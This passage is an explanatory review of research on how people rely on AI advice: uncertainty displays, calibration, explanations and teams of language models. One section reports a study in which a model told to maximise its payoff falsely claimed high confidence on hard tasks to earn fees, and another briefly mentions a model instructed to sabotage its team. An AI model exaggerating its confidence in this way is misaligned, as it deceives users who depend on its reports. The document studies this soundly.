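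Participants also received feedback after every trial. They could not have learned anything without it, because the dots gave no clue. Jones and colleagues likewise found that an AI's record mattered only when people learned the correct answers, and they suggest that much everyday use of AI lacks such feedback. Users would have to judge questions that nobody can settle by relying on what they had learned from other questions, as they would with a human adviser.

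### Marks on words, diagrams of claims and single scores

A long answer may combine well-known facts with doubtful ones, so a single confidence percentage may not show which parts are doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed displays help. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers and search the web.

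One group saw no information about uncertainty. The second saw words on a red background, which was darker for words the model had given a lower probability. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty value for each. The fourth saw a single uncertainty value for the whole answer.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Agreed overall | Own accuracy |
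|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 67% | 66% |
| Single words | 89% | 57% | 73% | 65% |
| Claims and arguments | 82% | 52% | 67% | 65% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 66% | 62% |

Marking doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often, by about 6 points whether its answer was right or wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so overall accuracy did not change. People may have assumed that the unmarked words were reliable. A word's probability is also a poor guide to its truth, because a model can split the probability between two words that mean the same thing.

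The diagram reduced outside checking but did not increase agreement. People searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% without uncertainty information, and followed fewer links. Yet they were less confident in their own answers, at 3.96 on a five-point scale compared with 4.25. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people examined the diagram instead of looking elsewhere. This could be harmful if an AI is wrong in a way that people cannot detect from its own arguments, although accuracy did not differ reliably between any of the groups in the experiment.

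The figure for the whole answer also made people less confident in their own answers (4.09), but did not reliably change agreement or outside checking. Doubt about the AI may have made people doubt themselves without giving them a way to find the truth. Even outside checking did not always help. One participant reported searching carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

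These results are stronger evidence against detailed displays than against calibrated ones. The researchers did not calibrate the uncertainty figures for whole answers or words because they wanted to test what current systems might show. They also had to calculate uncertainty differently for each display. Word marks came from the model's probabilities, while the other two displays used the model's own estimates, so the groups differed in more than the level of detail.

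*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of displaying advice from an AI that combined different types of data and was right 75% of the time. With one display, people followed 67.8% of its correct advice and 56.2% of its incorrect advice. With another, the rates were 77.4% and 64.6%. The gap between the two rates was about 12 points with the first display and 13 with the second, so people trusted the AI more with the second without being much better at telling good advice from bad.

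More trust could still have improved their decisions. If people had only two options, so that rejecting a wrong answer meant choosing the right one, the higher acceptance rates would have raised their accuracy from about 62% to 67%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI. A display that makes people accept more advice can therefore look successful when an AI is usually right and harmful when it is often wrong, even if it affects users the same way.

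### Certainty figures alongside the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI's certainty together with documents they could use to check it. The 208 participants considered eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build one. The AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two documents on which the AI had based its verdict, and they either used the verdict or said that the claim needed more research.

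Participants used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was above 50% and 47% of the time when it was below. But they used 73% of its correct verdicts and only 36% of its incorrect ones. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the same experiment and is the source of the figures in the previous section on people's confidence in their decisions.

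The researchers chose the claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among correct and incorrect verdicts. The AI's stated certainty therefore could not help participants find its mistakes, yet it changed their use of the AI by 16 points. The 37-point difference between correct and incorrect verdicts must have come from something else, most likely the documents. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the AI's certainty in 31%.

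About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier experiments, people followed links to outside websites only 10% to 28% of the time. Putting the evidence on the same screen probably encouraged people to open it, though the task also directed their attention to whether the AI was reliable.

Some participants also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. Neither changed how often people used correct or incorrect verdicts, but only 55% to 57% of those who saw an explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those who saw just the verdict and its certainty. Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram similarly reduced web searches, so a fuller account of an AI's reasoning can reduce checking even when it doesn't change how often people agree with the AI.

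Every participant saw a certainty figure, so the experiment does not show whether having one is better than having none. The figures were also hard to interpret. The AI's verdict on the windmill claim was "False" with 31% certainty. Someone who took this as the chance that the verdict was right would conclude that the claim was probably true, but the researchers had calculated certainty on a different scale. Choosing "more research" also avoids a mistake without finding the answer, so the experiment measured how well people screened the AI's verdicts, not how well they judged the claims.

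### When users know something the AI does not

The strongest case for showing uncertainty comes from Poelitz and colleagues, who used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes pieces and an AI, GPT-4.1, finds and places them. Only the person can see the target pattern, and only the AI can see the 24 available pieces. If the person asks for the pink spiral piece and there are two, the AI may pick the wrong one.

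In the study, 210 people read the recorded conversations from the instruction giver's point of view. They judged whether the AI had chosen the right piece, which it had only 36% of the time, and said whether they would accept the move. One group saw just the AI's original message, and a second also saw a precise description of the piece. A third saw the description plus a hedge on about half of the wrong moves, which the researchers chose using the correct answers. For a fourth group, the AI's own uncertainty determined which moves had a hedge. The fifth saw the original message and the board.

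| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Suitable responses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

The last column shows the share of suitable decisions, meaning accepting a right move or refusing a wrong one, calculated from the two acceptance rates and the AI's 36% accuracy. By this measure, people who saw accurate hedges did about as well as people who could see the board. Trust, discrimination and intended decisions all improved, which did not happen together in the experiments on medical questions or multiple-choice tests. However, participants only said what they would do in a recorded game, so their choices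 had no effect on it.

Much of the improvement came from the description alone, which let people compare the chosen piece with the one they wanted. They were no less likely to think that the AI sounded confident. Adding accurate hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by a further 21 points. No real system could place hedges this accurately, because it would need to know which moves were wrong.

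When the AI's own uncertainty determined the hedges, people were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than with descriptions alone, and may have been worse. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, barely above the 64% of all moves that were wrong. People accepted 49% of the right moves that were hedged, while those who saw the same moves without hedges accepted 87%. The group that saw hedges also accepted unhedged wrong moves slightly more often than the description group did (62% compared with 56%), perhaps because the lack of a hedge reassured them.

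Good average calibration would not have prevented this. Across a larger set of moves, GPT-4.1's stated confidence about which piece was meant averaged 55%, and it was right 53% of the time. On the moves in the study, however, its stated confidence distinguished right choices from wrong ones no better than chance. An AI can therefore mislead people about individual answers even when it reports its confidence honestly and has no incentive to overstate it.

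This case and the one studied by Zhang and colleagues suggest checking, before adding a display, how accurate people are on the questions where the AI reports low confidence, rather than how accurate they are on average. If they are more accurate than the AI on those questions, or have documents that settle the answer, a reliable warning helps them see when to rely on their own judgment or the documents. If they find the same questions hard, the warning can make them more cautious without making them right more often. Someone who can decline to answer may still benefit, since they can avoid a serious mistake without knowing the right answer.

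Shared misconceptions are a particular problem because an AI may remain confident when it repeats them. When Poelitz and colleagues added look-alike pieces to the puzzle, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' uncertainty barely increased. They often settled on one look-alike and were nearly as confident in it as they had been in the right piece, much as a person may confidently name Sydney as Australia's capital. A warning based on the AI's uncertainty would miss many of these errors, but a user who knew which piece she wanted could catch them from an accurate description of the AI's choice.

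## What a demonstration adds to a calibrated figure: formal results and tests on teams of AI models

In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, people learned from a hedge that a move might be wrong, but a description of the chosen piece let them see whether it was.

In the earlier case, a person is right 60% of the time, and an AI truthfully shows 90% confidence on half of the questions and 50% on the rest. The table shows what happens on 100 two-option questions of each type, assuming their mistakes are independent.

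| | AI shows 90% | AI shows 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 54 | 30 |
| Only the AI right | 36 | 20 |
| Only the person right | 6 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 20 |

As before, the person does best to follow the AI when it shows 90% and her own judgment when it shows 50%. She is then right 75% of the time, the average of 90% and 60%.

Now suppose that whoever is right can always prove it to the other. The pair fails only when both are wrong, which happens on 4% of one half and 20% of the other:

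(0.5 × 96%) + (0.5 × 80%) = 88%

The 13-point difference comes from the 6 questions on which she wrongly follows the AI and the 20 on which she wrongly keeps her own answer. The confidence display helps her choose the source that is right more often on questions of that type but, unlike a proof, it doesn't show her when that source is wrong on a particular question.

Her own confidence would help only a little. If she knew a fifth of the answers, guessed the others and could tell which she knew, she could keep the answers she knew and otherwise follow the AI when it showed 90%. This would raise her accuracy from 75% to 76%.

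The 88% is a ceiling because it assumes that every right answer comes with a proof. If the AI shows 50% confidence because it is guessing at random, it has no proof to offer when it happens to be right. But if it worked out every answer, made a mistake in half of them and couldn't tell which, its working could show which answers are right even though its confidence is the same for all of them.

Wrong answers can also come with persuasive arguments. When the sources disagree, following the more reliable one gives the right answer on 33% of all questions and the wrong one on 13%. If arguments corrected half of these wrong choices but overturned a fifth of the right ones, her accuracy would stay at about 75%. Arguments that persuade almost as well for wrong answers as for right ones, like those of Jones and colleagues' chatbots, could easily do more harm than good.

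### When a team can beat both its members

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. In the simplest version, each question has two possible answers, and the team keeps any answer on which its members agree. Its accuracy then depends on how it settles disagreements:

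team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of questions on which the team rightly sides with the person − share on which it wrongly does

The same equation holds with the person and the AI swapped. A team therefore beats both members only if it is right more than half the time when it sides with the person and more than half the time when it sides with the AI. In the example, a team that follows the more reliable source sides with the person rightly on 15% of all questions and wrongly on 10%, which adds 5 points to the AI's 70%. With proofs, the figures are 18% and 0%, so the team scores 88%.

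This result does not require independent errors or accurate confidence. But it does little more than identify the disagreements a team must resolve correctly, and it offers no way to resolve them.

Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven datasets in which medical professionals made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table show how often they were right and wrong after a disagreement.

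| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Kept own answer: right / wrong | Switched to the AI's: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
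| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |

The final decisions beat both the clinicians and the AI on the last three tasks, where the clinicians had started out more accurate than the AI. For the four failures, the counts reported by Campagner and colleagues suggest that clinicians lost accuracy mainly by trusting themselves too much. When clinicians disagreed with the AI on those tasks, those who were right gave up their answer only 9% to 15% of the time, while those who were wrong kept theirs 59% to 84% of the time. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its mistakes. But if the main problem was overconfidence, a proof of the AI's correct answers would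 have helped the clinicians more than a warning about its wrong ones.

With spinal X-rays, clinicians sometimes changed an answer that they and the AI had agreed on, which made 10 diagnoses right and 16 wrong. They still did better than either alone because they settled disagreements well. The general form of the theorem allows for this, since it requires the net gain from disagreements to exceed any net loss from overturning shared answers.

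### Shared mistakes and sensitivity to one's own errors

The earlier formula for a pair that follows its more confident member assumed independent mistakes. The error correlation, *ρ*, measures how far their mistakes overlap. It is 0 when errors are independent and, for two equally accurate members, 1 when they always fail together. If each member has accuracy *a*, and *q* is again the chance that the right one is the more confident in a disagreement, then

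pair accuracy = *a* + 2*a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *ρ*)(*q* − ½)

With *a* at 60% and *q* at 0.7, an error correlation of 0.5 reduces the pair's accuracy from 69.6% to 64.8%. If proofs always worked, *q* would be 1, but the same correlation would still reduce the pair's accuracy from 84% to 72%, because nobody can demonstrate an answer that neither member has. If the mistakes in the opening example overlapped as much as possible, proofs would add nothing to the 75%.

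In this formula, a positive link between confidence and correctness still helps unless the errors overlap completely. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue for a stricter limit, a certain error correlation above which no rule for combining two answers and two confidence figures can beat the better member. They assume that each source receives evidence with normally distributed noise and bases its confidence on that evidence. In their model, as errors overlap more, both sources are unsure in a growing share of the remaining disagreements, so *q* falls towards a half.

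Gains also depend on discrimination, which they call metacognitive sensitivity. In their model, an AI that is less confident when it is likely to be wrong may help a team more than a more accurate AI that is always confident.

Guo and colleagues tested the model on 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI that classified images. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points on average in pairs below the predicted limit and did not reliably rise in the others. These results support the direction of the effect more than the exact formulas, which are approximations for sources that do little better than chance. One formula implies that two independent sources, both guessing, could reach 75% on two-option questions, but no rule for combining two guesses can exceed 50%.

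The results also don't cover discussions in which members produce new answers. Guo and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

### An AI that gains from sounding sure

The person in the opening example reaches 75% only because the AI reports its confidence truthfully. Thomas and McFadyen's speakers had a reason to be truthful because they wanted the same outcome as their listeners. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) instead models an AI that earns a fee whenever someone gives it a task.

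In the version they tested, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself for 0.50 with certain success, or pay the AI 0.10 to try. Paying the AI is the better choice if its chance of success is above 60%. The AI privately learns whether its chance is 85% or 15%, reports one of these figures, and keeps the fee even if it fails. The game has two rounds. The user does not know how honest or able the AI is, and she sees whether it succeeds only if she gives it the task.

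Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side could gain by acting differently). Suppose the user believes every report is honest. If an AI reports an 85% chance of success and then fails, she blames bad luck, because 15% of such tasks fail anyway. An AI facing a hard task can therefore gain by falsely claiming 85%, because it collects the fee and keeps its reputation for honesty.

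How often the AI exaggerates depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it exaggerates on every hard task. If one failure would lose her trust, it exaggerates on every hard task when the current fee matters enough compared with the next one, and on only some hard tasks otherwise. The AI may also hide its confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks most AIs are dishonest.

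The user in the model updates her beliefs perfectly but considers only the current round when she decides. The AI loses only future work when it fails, so a contract that penalized it for failures would change its incentives.

The researchers tested whether a language model would behave this way by putting gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, in the AI's role. They gave it its true chance of success, described it as "strategic" and instructed it to maximise its payoff. In about 4,000 responses, it reported an 85% chance of success on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. With four other versions of the prompt, it did so on 62% to 86% of the hard tasks. The model exaggerated less than the theory predicts, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would give it the task.

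The model was given the true figure, so poor self-knowledge cannot explain these reports. But it was also told to pursue its own payoff, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary assistant would exaggerate without that instruction. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback might create a similar incentive, though they did not test this.

They also gave the model real maths questions without telling it its chance of success, and asked each question once plainly and once within the game. In the game, its average confidence rose from 82.2% to 85.8% and its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 66.5%, so its overconfidence doubled. Nearly two-thirds of that increase came from the drop in accuracy, which the researchers could not explain. The model's confidence also distinguished less well between right and wrong answers, which is clearer evidence that the incentive mattered.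 It was 28.5 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when asked plainly, but only 13.9 points more confident in the game.

A listener cannot fully correct for this kind of exaggeration, because easy and hard tasks often receive the same figure. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to adjust for an overconfident AI because its figures still separated right answers from wrong ones. If half of all tasks were easy and the AI exaggerated at the measured rates, tasks reported at 85% would succeed only about 60% of the time, and the user would gain almost nothing by delegating. Arghal and colleagues estimate that a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of the benefit of having an honest AI. About 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew how often the AI exaggerated.

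A user who can check a proof does not need to know why the AI offered it. But she still depends on the AI to provide one, and an AI that benefits from being given tasks has no reason to point out its own mistakes.

### Whether an explanation is a demonstration

AI systems can easily produce explanations, but an explanation demonstrates an answer only if the reader can use it to tell whether the answer is right. Such an explanation should make people more likely to accept correct answers and to reject wrong ones.

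In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. In their first experiment, 27 master's students worked on puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a map of the parts of the image that had most affected the AI's answer. They could change their answer at each stage, and they earned money for each puzzle they got right.

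| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised students' accuracy but not their confidence, whereas the explanation raised only their confidence. In an analysis of 206 trials, accuracy stayed at 34% after students read an explanation of a wrong AI answer and fell slightly, from 65% to 62%, after an explanation of a right one. The explanations did not help in either case, though an experiment with 27 people could miss a small benefit. Steyvers and colleagues also found that long explanations raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy.

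A later experiment by the same researchers had a very different result. Eighty students answered ten verbal logic questions of the kind used in law school admission tests. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Each student saw the AI's answer in one of four forms.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Chose it when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
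|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped students accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones, as a demonstration should. The students were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. No group answered without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether they also did better than they would have alone. Even with the explanations, they left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

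One likely reason for the difference between the two tasks is that a logic question contains the text a reader needs to check an argument. A careful reader can notice when an explanation of a wrong answer relies on something the passage doesn't support. For the visual puzzles, students had to translate the explanation back into shapes and positions, which Cohen and colleagues suggest is harder. The researchers also used different AI models for the two tasks, so the quality of the explanations may have contributed to the difference.

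The logic experiment does not compare explanations with well-calibrated probabilities, because the AI often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers. Students who saw only the probabilities therefore had little warning of its mistakes.

### AI teams that knew who the expert was

Researchers can choose exactly what each member of a team of AI models knows, which lets them test whether an expert can prevail without a demonstration. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four language models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. In two of the tasks, the team ranked 15 items by usefulness, after a crash on the Moon in one and a fire at sea in the other. In some trials the researchers gave one model the official expert reasoning for every item, and in some of these they also told the other models who the expert was.

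Knowing who the expert was made little difference. The team's ranking error was 79% higher than the expert's on the Moon task and 56% higher on the sea task when the team did not know, and 82% and 59% higher when it did. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was.

The transcripts suggest that the models compromised too readily. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit was not very useful because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in temperature-controlled spacesuits. Another model called the point valid but still proposed ranking the unit in the middle. Teams that compromised more did worse on the Moon task, and those that deferred to the expert did better. This tendency to compromise may also explain why a model instructed to sabotage the team did little harm.

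The researchers describe this as a failure of demonstrability, but the other models could not check an official ranking for themselves. The experiment is better evidence that those models did not defer to a known authority. Teams also failed to use their members' knowledge on problems with provable answers. On 100 maths problems, teams that were not told which member was the expert got 63% right, while their best member alone got 73.5%.

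On that set and four other benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the teams' accuracy fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of what they would have reached under truth wins. Except on the maths problems, the teams were within two points of the best single model. When Pappu and colleagues told the teams which member was strongest on each question, they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks but still fell short of the accuracy expected under truth wins.

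### Measuring demonstrability in AI teams

Later that year, a partly overlapping group of researchers found that better-organised discussion could take teams past the truth-wins ceiling (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*). They let teams of three models develop reusable instructions for working together, such as checking one another's reasoning step by step. The team ran up to ten of these strategies on each new problem, and one member chose among the resulting solutions. The researchers used models from 2024 and 2025 because stronger ones would have left little room for improvement.

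On five sets of maths and physics problems, the team averaged 66.7%. Its strongest member averaged 48.8% alone, or 58.7% with about as much computation as the whole team used. At least one member initially had the right answer on 59.0% of problems, so the team must have solved some problems that no member had right initially.

One contest problem required the number of divisors of 2⁴ × 3³ × 5² × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 × 23. All three models first gave wrong answers. During the discussion, one found this product but counted five primes after 5² instead of six, which gives 1,920 divisors instead of 3,840. Another pointed out the miscount, and the third checked the correction. As with the bat-and-ball problem, anyone can verify the mistake once someone points it out.

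A different team of AI models worked on science, general knowledge and logic problems. It produced at least one correct solution for 87.9% of them but chose a correct one for only 72.8%, so for about 15% of problems it had a correct answer but failed to select it.

The researchers measured how recognisable correct reasoning was by showing ten other models a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, in both orders and without saying which was correct. The score for each benchmark is how often these models picked the correct solution, and 50% is chance.

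| Benchmark | Strongest member alone | Team's gain, in points | Panel picked correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, a maths contest | 42.2% | 29.0 | 68.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 20.8 | 55.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 64.4% | 20.3 | 55.0% |
| BBEH, logic | 45.3% | 10.7 | 53.7% |
| GPQA, science | 72.7% | 7.3 | 53.4% |
| HMMT 2026, a maths contest | 26.3% | 13.1 | 51.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 79.7% | 2.7 | 51.7% |
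| TheoremQA, physics | 71.1% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The eight benchmarks ranked in nearly the same order by panel score as by team gain, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. If panel score and team gain were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur only about once in 200 times. The correlation stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark was left out.

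However, three of the eight benchmarks are the same contest in successive years, and these three rank highest on both measures. If their average counts as a single result, the correlation falls to 0.77, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about one time in ten. The teams also had more room to improve on some benchmarks than on others. Measuring each gain as a share of the strongest member's errors reduces the original correlation to 0.74. The comparison also combines two teams, and the one that worked on maths and physics had most of the large gains.

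The scores are mostly close to chance. On physics, the panel preferred the wrong reasoning more often than the right. The panel was made up of small or older models, so a low score may mean that these judges could not follow the reasoning, even if the team members could.

Eight benchmarks are enough to suggest that teams gain more where members can recognise each other's correct reasoning, but not to establish how strong the link is or that it is causal. *The Task Space* found a similar pattern among human groups, which makes a coincidence less likely. A more direct test, which Pappu and colleagues leave to future work, would make the reasoning on the same problems easier to check and measure whether the teams' accuracy improved.
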